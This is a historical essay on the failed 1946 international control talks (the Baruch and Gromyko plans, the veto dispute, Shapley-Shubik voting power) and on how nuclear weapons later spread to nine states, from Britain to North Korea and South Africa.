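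President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment. He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work, and wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto such penalties, but Baruch proposed removing that veto in atomic matters.

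Acheson's committee and the advisers had unanimously opposed putting sanctions into the plan. They were content to rely on the warning that a seizure would give. They estimated that other countries would have about a year in which they could go to war before the offender had a threatening number of bombs. Baruch estimated three months to a year and did not think that was enough.

He also weakened the Authority's control over mining, proposing that it have "dominion" over uranium and thorium but need not own the mines. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as a transfer of mining and refining to private industry. Wu adds that a later American memorandum still gave the Authority ownership of all uranium and thorium once produced, so the change mattered more to mining companies than to would-be bomb makers.

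Baruch was more explicit than Acheson about the bombs themselves. He said the United States would stop making them and dispose of its stock once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments. He said that before a country gave up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it".

Zaidi and Dafoe list an early survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of Baruch's plan. The survey was already in the advisers' March report, which called control of raw materials the Authority's first job. The order of steps that most disadvantaged the Soviet Union therefore came from the report that people usually remember as the generous one. Baruch made that order stricter by requiring everything else, including penalties, to be in place before the United States gave up its bombs.

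### Gromyko's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft convention. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week, countries that joined would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. A committee would then work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

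Disarming the only owner first has an obvious appeal on grounds of fairness, and the three-month deadline was firm, while the American plan offered none. The trouble was that enforcement fell to each government, which would punish violators within its own borders, as Gromyko confirmed in July, according to another newspaper report, *Soviet's Proposal*. This might work against a rogue engineer, but not when the government itself is building the bomb. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered Gromyko by listing older bans that had failed, on poisoned wells, small explosive projectiles and dum-dum bullets. He added that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, yet the major powers had gone on researching both.

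By 1947 Soviet diplomats had come to accept periodic inspections of declared plants, though they refused to let inspectors live in the country. The Commission's majority complained that the Soviet proposals virtually ignored undeclared plants, which a country would use if it wanted to cheat.

### The two sequences side by side

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Governments negotiate a charter, and the United States discloses enough theory for them to judge it | Governments sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons |
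| Second | The Authority opens and surveys uranium and thorium in every country | Any state with bombs destroys them within three months |
| Third | The Authority takes control of the ore and then of the dangerous plants, and builds similar plants in other countries | Each state passes laws within six months to punish violators at home |
| Last | With controls and penalties working, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | Governments agree on inspection and control under the Security Council, where the veto applies |

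Each side had to ask what it would have lost if the other withdrew at that point. The answers below follow from the terms of the plans, though the exact order of the middle steps in the American plan was still undecided.

| Point of breakdown | Soviet loss if Washington walks away | American loss if Moscow walks away |
|---|---|---|
| American plan, after the first disclosures | None | Some secrecy, which might save a rival up to one year in five |
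| American plan, after the survey | Secrecy about its ore and much of its territory | Very little, since it keeps its bombs, plants and stocks |
| American plan, after the transfer of ore and plants | Control of its own uranium, and with it any independent bomb programme | Much of its know-how and its monopoly of plants, but it keeps its bombs and can seize the plants on its soil |
| American plan, after disposal of the bombs | As above, but the two sides now have similar plants | Its bombs and most of its lead |
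| Soviet plan, after signature | The legal right to build bombs | The same right |
| Soviet plan, after three months | Nothing more, since it has no bombs to destroy | All its bombs, though not its plants or know-how |
| Soviet plan, after inspection begins | Some secrecy | Some secrecy, on top of the bombs |

If the United States had let the Authority finish its survey and then declared the controls inadequate, it would have had a map of Soviet uranium and still had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Americans gave up little in the early stages, so they could abandon the process partway and lose almost nothing. This power came entirely from the order of the steps, since no clause granted it.

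Gromyko's order of steps would have given Moscow a similar power, because the Soviet Union could have refused any inspection it disliked once the bombs were gone. Wu notes that Soviet diplomats themselves recognised that nothing guaranteed a second agreement. Baruch asked why America alone should disarm for the sake of goodwill, and Truman told him that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

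The Soviet plan posed a real risk to the United States, but a smaller one than Truman implied. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947. It would have kept Hanford, Oak Ridge and the people who ran them, so it could have rebuilt its stock before any other country could have built one. The Soviet delegates agreed that nobody should destroy the fissile material inside the bombs, but they offered no rule for who would hold it. Without inspectors, Moscow could not have checked that the Americans had destroyed their bombs, so Gromyko's plan required a good deal of trust from his own government as well.

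A fairer sequence would probably have matched the two sides' steps, for example by stopping American bomb production on the day the survey began. Acheson's letter left room for that, and Bush had argued that clearly defined stages would give other countries more confidence that the United States would keep its word. But Washington never named a date or a stage. In a later General Assembly debate, according to a United Nations record, the Soviet representative was still quoting Acheson's letter against the Americans, and another delegate complained that he quoted it out of context.

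The Commission's majority proposed that the Commission itself judge when one stage was complete and the next could begin. Whether this made the order of the stages any fairer depended on who controlled a majority of its votes.

### What the veto was worth

In 1954, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the American economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. In their model, the members of a council vote yes one after another in some order, and the member whose yes carries the motion casts the deciding vote. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which that member casts the deciding vote.

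The Security Council of 1946 had 11 members. A motion of substance needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. One of the six other members could decide only by coming exactly seventh, with all five permanent members and one other non-permanent member ahead of it. There are 5 choices for that other member, 6! = 720 ways to arrange the six who come before, and 4! = 24 ways to arrange the four who come after. This gives

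5 × 720 × 24 = 86,400 orderings out of 11! = 39,916,800,

or one in 462, which is about 0.2 per cent. The six non-permanent members together have 1.3 per cent. The five permanent members share the remaining 98.7 per cent, about 19.7 per cent each.

Without vetoes, each of the 11 members has an equal share of the power, 9.1 per cent. On this measure, Baruch's proposal would have cut both Soviet and American power over atomic punishments by the same amount, a little more than half. A country like Mexico or Egypt would have had 42 times as much power as before. For the weaker states, this looks like a large step towards fairness.

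The index, however, ignores alliances because it counts every ordering as equally likely. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission consisted of the Security Council's members plus Canada, and ten of its 12 members ended up supporting the American position. Nine of those ten sat on the Council. If the nine always vote together, they have two votes more than they need. Without vetoes, they decide everything, and the Soviet share is zero. With vetoes, nothing passes unless both the bloc and the Soviet Union agree, so each decides in half of the orderings. Poland, the remaining member, never decides anything. On this assumption, abolishing the veto would have cut the Soviet share from 50 per cent to zero, rather than from 19.7 to 9.1 per cent.

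Even a smaller bloc would have put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. The table shows the shares without vetoes when some members vote as a bloc and the rest, including the Soviet Union, vote separately.

| Size of the bloc | Bloc's share | Soviet share |
|---|---|---|
| No bloc | – | 9.1% |
| 5 members | 71.4% | 4.8% |
| 6 members | 83.3% | 3.3% |
| 7 members or more | 100% | 0% |

Some of the nine might well have hesitated to vote for a war, even after approving a report, so it is an exaggeration to treat them as a bloc that would never split. But Moscow had to plan for the worst case. In *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis says that the Soviets already believed the United States had an unfair advantage in the Council.

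American officials had a similar worry in 1945, when governments negotiated the United Nations Charter. They insisted on a veto of their own because they would not let the Council send American forces into action without American consent. Baruch now offered to give up that protection in atomic matters, but a country that could expect to be in the majority would lose much less than one that could expect to be outvoted.

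The veto may not have mattered much in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing Gregg Herken's archival history *The Winning Weapon*, judge that it was probably worthless strategically, since the only real sanction against a country with bombs was the threat of war. States could threaten war without the Council, and an American memorandum noted that the Charter already recognised a right of collective self-defence. The veto was mostly a legal obstacle, and by insisting on its removal Baruch gave the Soviet Union a good public reason to refuse. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who later wrote a history of the talks, thought the veto dispute let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". In 1947 Soviet diplomats proposed that the control body could take majority decisions "in appropriate cases", and Bechhoefer regretted that the Americans never explored which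 cases those were.

### Einstein and the four Soviet scientists

Scientists argued the same point in public, on a larger scale. In the autumn of 1947 Albert Einstein published an open letter to the UN General Assembly calling for a world government. If the Soviet Union would not join, he wrote, other countries should begin without it and allow it to join later.

Four leading Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov, Abram Ioffe, Nikolai Semyonov and Alexander Frumkin, answered Einstein that November in the Moscow weekly *New Times*. They wrote about him respectfully but were scathing about his proposal, arguing that a world state would be a cover for the world supremacy of capitalist monopolies. They said the Soviet people had won their independence through revolution and war, and supporters of world government were now asking them to give it up voluntarily. They also argued that a partial world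 government without the Soviet Union would be a bloc against it.

Einstein replied to the Soviet scientists in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* early in 1948. He accepted that their country had reasons for suspicion after the foreign interventions and the German invasion, and he shared some of their dislike of capitalism. But he found it odd that they condemned anarchy in the economy while defending it among states. He argued that unlimited sovereignty let every country keep the right to pursue its aims by war, and that avoiding total destruction had to come before any other aim.

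The four could hardly have published a different opinion under Stalin, but they asked a good question. A supranational authority takes on the character of whoever controls it, and in 1947 the United States had the bomb, the richest economy and most of the votes. Einstein replied that the danger was too great to let this objection block such an authority, which is close to Ford's later argument for putting survival ahead of fairness. That may be right about the stakes, but it leaves largely unanswered how a state that expects to be in a permanent minority would protect itself.

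### The vote and the reasons for failure

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the six months after Baruch's speech as a debate in name only, in which neither side budged. On 31 December 1946 the Commission voted on a report that largely followed the American plan. Ten members were in favour and none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. As Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a report from the time, describes it, Gromyko had renewed his demand for an early ban that morning, but the majority wanted any ban to be part of one all-embracing control treaty. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council. It took place in the Commission, where a Soviet abstention could not stop anything. The report then went to the Council, where a Soviet veto could.)

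The ten included Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, none of which had a bomb or any prospect of getting one soon. Their votes are some evidence that states without the weapon could accept the American terms. They had little to fear from the early survey because they had no secret programme to expose, and they would have gained a voice in punishing the great powers. But they also had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, so their votes are not strong evidence.

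Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, blamed the Soviet refusal on unfair terms in October 1946, when he condemned the American plan as a device for keeping the atomic monopoly. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Stalin's own papers. The historian David Holloway points out in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan.

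The papers also show how Moscow came to make its one visible concession. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later. Holloway does not conclude that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so they needed a counter-proposal that sounded reasonable. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, likewise report that Moscow did not expect anyone to accept Gromyko's plan and proposed it as propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

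Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, the Soviet decision was partly a response to what Stalin expected from Washington. A better American offer might have changed that expectation. This seems unlikely, given how early the Soviet programme began and how much Stalin disliked foreign inspectors, but it was never tested because the United States never made such an offer.

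Stalin was probably right about Truman. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't". Groves was telling people that the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed only three. In July 1946, soon after the talks began, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini atoll, and Congress passed a law forbidding the exchange of industrial atomic information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that safeguards were effective. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating partly for propaganda. They also mention the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. Whatever Baruch intended, the detail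 and effort that went into the March report make it hard to believe that the people who wrote it meant it as propaganda.

General mistrust made agreement harder largely because it made the terms harder to settle, though it is sometimes given as a separate cause. There was plenty of mistrust. In February and March 1946 alone, a Soviet spy ring was exposed, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for leaving Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. If each government had trusted the other to finish what it started, the order of the steps and the veto would hardly have mattered. Because they did not, each insisted on an order that left the other exposed and took the other's insistence as proof of bad faith.

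Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. That seems right, and it limits what the case can show about fairness. A fairer timetable would probably not have won Stalin over in 1946, but the unfair one made his refusal easy to defend and spared Washington from deciding whether it would really give up the bomb.

Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the March report, wrote in January 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but that Americans still had to ask why they had failed in something so important to them. Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer blamed his own government for preaching openness while guarding its secrets, and for leaving the matter to United Nations committees instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly. Bohr had asked for such an approach in 1944.

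The Commission produced two more reports and in May 1948 declared an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed the reports in the Security Council that summer, and the General Assembly then endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, so the question of when the only country with the bomb would disarm no longer applied.

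## How the bomb spread

The Soviet test of 29 August 1949 surprised Washington. Five days earlier, CIA analysts had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, as Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. They were wrong partly because they trusted too much in denial, the policy of keeping a weapon from spreading by withholding knowledge, material and equipment. Governments later tried denial on allies, buyers of civil reactors and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It slowed many programmes, but nine states built the bomb after the United States. One of them, South Africa, later gave it up.

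### Secrets that leaked and knowledge that others rediscovered

After the war the American government relied on secrecy and buying up uranium. General Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, and from April 1946 Washington and its allies restricted exports of equipment that might help to process uranium. They were less strict about the science. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb worked, and in August 1945 the US government published the Smyth report, an official account of the basic physics, which Wu mentions in *The Baruch Plan*.

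Soviet physicists could have worked out much of the rest. Early in the war Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a paper on how to calculate how much material a chain reaction needs. He and Otto Frisch then used it for the secret memorandum that started the British bomb project. Two physicists in Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper for a similar calculation, as Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

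Spying sped up the Soviet bomb project, though Moscow made little use of it at first. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow by October 1941, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. The most valuable material came later from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. He described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the programme, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spying, which means perfect secrecy would have gained the United States two or three years.

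The attempt to monopolize uranium failed because there was more of it than anyone had thought. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium, but in 1946 they found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet atomic project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

American analysts missed this despite having good evidence. From late 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, reported that the plant was sending purified calcium to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year, and there was no plausible non-nuclear use for that much calcium of such purity. The analysts saw that this pointed to a large programme. But pre-war geological surveys showed too little Soviet ore to supply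 one, and the analysts assumed that denial was working. They therefore concluded that the programme was going badly, when the shipments were evidence that denial had failed.

(The programme really was late, by its own timetable. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from July 1948, mentions that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress a year earlier. That fits Holloway's account, in which the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had at first promised a bomb in 1947.)

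Vannevar Bush, the scientist-administrator James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought that the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that secrecy rules stifled their arguments. In polls from September 1945, about 90 per cent of Americans also thought that the United States could not keep the secret for long, and about 70 per cent did not want to share it.

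Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's idea of telling Stalin about the bomb early, but came to doubt that a fairer offer would have stopped him from seeking one. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case, because Stalin feared the American monopoly more than the weapon itself. Some frankness before Hiroshima might still have made relations less hostile afterwards.

### Allies cut off and allies helped

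British scientists had helped build the American bomb, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee expected the cooperation to continue. But the McMahon Act of 1946 restricted exchanges of atomic information even with close allies. Andrew Brown notes that the act covered civilian as well as military information and made disclosure punishable by death, and that the Americans considered it to have replaced all the wartime agreements with Britain.

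Withholding nuclear technology from Britain had little chance of stopping it from building a bomb, because its scientists had just come home from Los Alamos. On 8 January 1947 a small group of ministers agreed to start work on a British bomb, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), a post on the British government's History of Government blog. The ministers responsible for spending were not there, and the country could not afford the project. American officials argued that a plant in Britain would be insecure and would not fit with the talks on international control. Attlee rejected both arguments. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

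People who argue that Britain wanted the bomb for status usually quote Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, who supposedly said that the country had to have one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". An official recalled the remark on television 35 years later, and the minutes record Bevin's views in more measured terms. Britain also had a security motive, since NATO was more than two years away and nobody had promised to defend the country with nuclear weapons. An account published by the British Academy finds a third motive in official papers from later years, the desire for influence in Washington and a place among the leading powers in arms talks.

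American cooperation might have kept Britain from building a fully separate programme. It is less likely that cooperation would have prevented a British bomb, because Attlee wanted one that did not depend on American goodwill. The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, the year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Other allies could easily conclude that the way to get American help was to first build a bomb on their own.

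France built its own bomb even though it had belonged to NATO from the start and so had an American promise of defence. Its government began secret work on the bomb in December 1954. In 1956 the United States forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, which strengthened the French case for independence. France tested a bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, although the UN General Assembly had asked it not to. Charles de Gaulle later questioned the American promise, asking President Kennedy whether Americans would really trade New York for Paris.

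Israel, which had joined that attack on Egypt, got the help that Washington had refused its own allies. In October 1957 France agreed to build a large reactor for Israel at Dimona, and French companies helped with a secret plant for separating plutonium. No treaty forbade this, and France did not insist on inspections. De Gaulle tried to end the help in 1960, but French companies were allowed to finish much of the work. Kennedy then pressed Israel to accept visits by American scientists, but the Israelis hid the separation plant from them. The visits stopped in 1969, when President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would not announce its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up.

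Israel's leaders remembered the Holocaust, and their country had hostile neighbours on every land border and no formal ally. In 1963 David Ben-Gurion, then prime minister, asked Kennedy for a joint American and Soviet guarantee of the region's borders, and then for a security treaty with the United States. Kennedy agreed to neither. A treaty might have slowed Israel's nuclear project, but the project was already about six years old, and Ben-Gurion would not have relied on a foreign promise alone.

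### Soviet help to China

The Soviet Union, China's nuclear-armed ally, first helped the Chinese nuclear program and then stopped. Mao's government decided in January 1955 to build an atomic bomb. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces the Soviet help to Nikita Khrushchev's struggle for power after Stalin's death, when he needed Mao's political support. In return, he at first provided a research reactor, training and help in finding uranium, all officially for peaceful purposes. In 1957 Mao backed him against rivals who had tried to remove him, and that October the Soviet Union agreed to supply equipment for enriching uranium and a model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints.

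Moscow alone set the controls on this trade. Soviet specialists could lecture only on the part of a 1951 bomb design that they had been responsible for, and some were so afraid of revealing secrets that they told their hosts only what had already been in the newspapers. Even so, at least 640 Soviet specialists worked on the Chinese programme, and one Chinese official put the number at more than a thousand.

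In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to doubt that Mao would handle nuclear weapons responsibly. A year later, in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), the Soviet leaders told the Chinese that they would not hand over the sample bomb for the time being. They said that Western governments might wreck the nuclear test ban talks if they learned of the transfer, and promised that Soviet weapons would protect the whole socialist camp. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960.

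China tested its bomb four years later, on 16 October 1964. Siegfried Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, thinks the split put the Chinese programme on a successful path that would have been unlikely if China had kept relying on Soviet help. Shen and Xia think the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed China considerably, but came too late to stop the programme and may have hardened Mao's resolve. Their view seems closer to the evidence, because by 1960 China already had trained people, designs and half-built plants, so its self-reliance started from a base that the Soviet Union had largely provided.

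American officials considered using force to stop China from building a bomb. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes contingency planning for an attack under Kennedy. A State Department study of April 1964 warned that a strike could miss important facilities and that China would then continue its program, and the government dropped the idea. Concern about China also pushed the United States towards a treaty. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said in late 1963 that American interest in a formal non-proliferation agreement was 95 per cent due to China.

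Mao's reasons are unusually well documented because he gave them in private as well as in public. In April 1956, the year after the United States threatened China with nuclear attack in an earlier crisis over Taiwan, he told the Politburo that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing". The public case was more about fairness. In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of the test, the Chinese government said it wanted to break the nuclear powers' monopoly, called the 1963 treaty against most kinds of testing a fraud, and promised never to use the bomb first. It added that China would not have needed the weapon if the world had abolished it. Foreign Minister Chen Yi was blunter about status. When Soviet critics mocked China for wanting bombs while its people lacked trousers, he replied, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb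 for China*, that China must have modern weapons even if it had to go without trousers.

The private version deserves more weight, but the two are compatible, since a state that resents threats will also resent a monopoly on making them. Stalin hinted at Soviet protection in 1950, and Khrushchev offered it in 1954 and 1959, but Mao still wanted a bomb, partly so that he would not depend on that protection. Abolition was the only offer the Chinese government said would have satisfied it, but nobody was offering that, and China was almost ten years into its programme when it said so.

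### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower partly reversed the policy of 1946. In his Atoms for Peace speech, he proposed that governments share nuclear material and knowledge for peaceful uses through an international agency, which became the IAEA in 1957. Congress loosened the McMahon Act in 1954, and the United States soon had agreements with dozens of countries. Secrecy had already failed twice, the Soviet Union was likely to make its own offers, and poorer countries wanted a share in what they expected to be the energy of the future. The programme was clearly fairer than the earlier policy. But research reactors produce some plutonium, and engineers trained for a civil programme can use that training in a military one.

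Canada agreed in 1955 to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised in writing to use both only for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier required inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist to carry them out. By 1965 Indian engineers had built a plant to separate plutonium, using a method that the United States had declassified. India therefore had the means to make a bomb before its leaders had decided whether to build one.

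China's nuclear test made the question of an Indian bomb urgent, because China had defeated India in a border war two years earlier. Late in 1964 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had opposed a bomb, allowed preliminary work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. The work lapsed in 1966 after the head of the programme, Homi Bhabha, died in a plane crash. In 1967 Shastri's successor, Indira Gandhi, sent her secretary, L. K. Jha, to Moscow, Washington and London to ask about guarantees against a nuclear attack, but he came back without one that India thought it could rely on.

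Gandhi approved a test in 1972, and India exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor on 18 May 1974. Canada, which had warned her in 1971 that it would not regard any explosion as peaceful, ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Other suppliers responded with export controls. India said it had kept its promise, because the explosion was for mining and earth-moving. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the test had not been all that peaceful.

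A firm guarantee would have had its best chance in the mid-1960s, when Indian leaders were divided and were asking for one, though the terms would have been hard to write because they also wanted to stay out of alliances. The argument that a guarantee would have worked is much weaker for 1972. India had just defeated Pakistan and signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, so it was arguably safer than in 1964. Gandhi left little record of her reasons, but the timing suggests that status, domestic politics and the scientists' ambitions mattered considerably, alongside the fear of China and the memory of the American aircraft carrier that Nixon had sent to the Bay of Bengal during the war.

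### A. Q. Khan's black market

Pakistan's programme was a response to India. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, said that if India built the bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves but would get one of their own. He started the programme as president in January 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the war with India. In prison before his execution in 1979, he gave the programme a second purpose, writing that the Christian, Jewish, Hindu and communist worlds had nuclear capability and that only Islamic civilisation had been without it.

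The controls of the 1970s were mostly national export lists and commercial secrecy. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the company that owns the enrichment plant at Almelo. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and, more usefully, the names of suppliers. Export lists covered complete enrichment machines better than their parts, so European companies could often sell him the parts legally. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in the 1970s because it wanted to watch him.

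The main obstacle to stopping Pakistan was that the governments able to do it cared more about other aims. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the enrichment programme. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it needed Pakistan as a base for the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 it agreed on a new $3.2 billion aid package. It did not cut off aid again until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could already build a bomb. China is widely reported to have given Pakistan a weapon design and fissile material.

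Khan then turned his buying network into a selling one. From the late 1980s it supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen and workshops in Europe, Dubai, Malaysia and elsewhere. Libya and Iran were both parties to the NPT. How much Pakistan's generals knew is still in dispute. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

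Libya was the network's most ambitious customer but also its least capable. Muammar Gaddafi had reportedly tried to buy a bomb from China in 1970, and he argued that Arabs needed the weapon because Israel had it. His officials ordered a complete enrichment plant from Khan in the 1990s but lacked the engineers to make it work. In October 2003 American and British officials had a German ship diverted to Italy, where they seized parts for the plant. Two months later Gaddafi gave up the programme in return for an end to sanctions and isolation. He had been negotiating since March, so the seizure probably hurried a decision he was already close to making.

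An offer worked with Libya because the country was far from having a bomb and its isolation was expensive. Pakistan was harder to persuade. From 1974 it proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, and it said repeatedly that it would join the NPT if India did. India always refused, citing China, so nobody can be sure that Pakistan meant it. After the Indian tests of May 1998, President Clinton offered Pakistan aid and aircraft if it did not test its own bombs, but it did so on 28 May. The American offer included no protection against Indian bombs or the Indian army. Equal terms with India might have changed Pakistan's decision, but they required India's agreement, and India's own terms depended on China.

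### North Korea: joining the treaty and leaving it

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had promised it power reactors in return. It did not accept inspections until 1992, and the inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two further sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

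By then North Korea had lost its main protector. The Soviet Union had recognised South Korea in 1990 and then collapsed, and the promised reactors never came. North Korean officials have consistently said they wanted the bomb because of American hostility. This explanation is self-serving, but the fear had some basis, since the United States had kept nuclear weapons in South Korea until 1991 and considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994.

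In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, and steps towards normal relations. The freeze lasted eight years. In that time the reactors fell far behind schedule, Congress delayed money for the oil, and North Korea bought enrichment technology from Pakistan's A. Q. Khan. The agreement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty three months later and tested a bomb in October 2006. It has been under UN sanctions ever since.

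Both governments broke parts of the deal, and each can argue that the other did so first. In the deal's favor, North Korea separated no known plutonium while the freeze lasted, though critics can argue that it used the time to find another route to a bomb. On balance the offer gained more time than threats had, but probably no offer would have made North Korea's leaders feel permanently safe without a bomb.

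### How long it took

The table gives the years from the decision to build a bomb to the first device. Decisions are often gradual and secret, so several of the dates are approximate.

| State | Channel | From decision to first device | Who helped | Who tried to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Own research | 1941–1945: about 4 years | Britain, Canada | Nobody |
| Soviet Union | Own research and espionage | 1945–1949: 4 years | Spies in the Allied projects, German specialists | United States, Britain |
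| Britain | Ally cut off | 1947–1952: nearly 6 years | Its own veterans of the American project | United States, by withholding help |
| France | Own civil and military programme | 1954–1960: about 5 years | Little outside help | United States, by withholding help; UN General Assembly |
| China | Ally helped, then cut off | 1955–1964: nearly 10 years | Soviet Union until 1960 | Soviet Union from 1959; United States considered force |
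| Israel | Ally helped | About 1957–1967: 10 years | France, Norway | United States, by visits and pressure |
| India | Civil programme | 1964–1974: 10 years, with a break | Canada, United States | Canada, by a warning |
| South Africa | Own enrichment plant | 1974–1979: about 5 years | United States, in civil research; perhaps Israel | United States, Soviet Union |
| Pakistan | Black market | 1972 to mid-1980s: about 12 years; test in 1998 | Khan's suppliers, China | United States, with a long break |
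| North Korea | Treaty member that left | Probably 1980s–2006: 20 years or more | Soviet Union, in civil research; Khan's network | United States, IAEA, neighbours |

The first four states took between four and six years to build the bomb. Of the six that followed, only South Africa was as quick. The others took about ten years or longer, even though the science was becoming easier to learn. Most of them were poorer and had less industry, which explains part of the difference, but the denial of technology and materials probably explains some of it too. Delay helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as the threat that made a government want the bomb.

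### South Africa's six bombs

In South Africa the threat did change. The country had large uranium deposits, a research reactor from Atoms for Peace and an enrichment plant that its own engineers had developed. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and joint pressure stopped the test, but the programme continued without testing. By the end of the 1980s South Africa had six finished bombs and parts for a seventh.

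President F. W. de Klerk revealed all this to parliament on 24 March 1993, after the bombs were gone. He said the government had wanted a deterrent because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, the Cuban troops who had been arriving in Angola since 1975, and its own isolation, which meant it could not count on outside help. It had never planned to use the bombs in battle. If the country had come under serious threat, the government would have told the United States and other powers about the bombs in confidence, to try to persuade them to step in.

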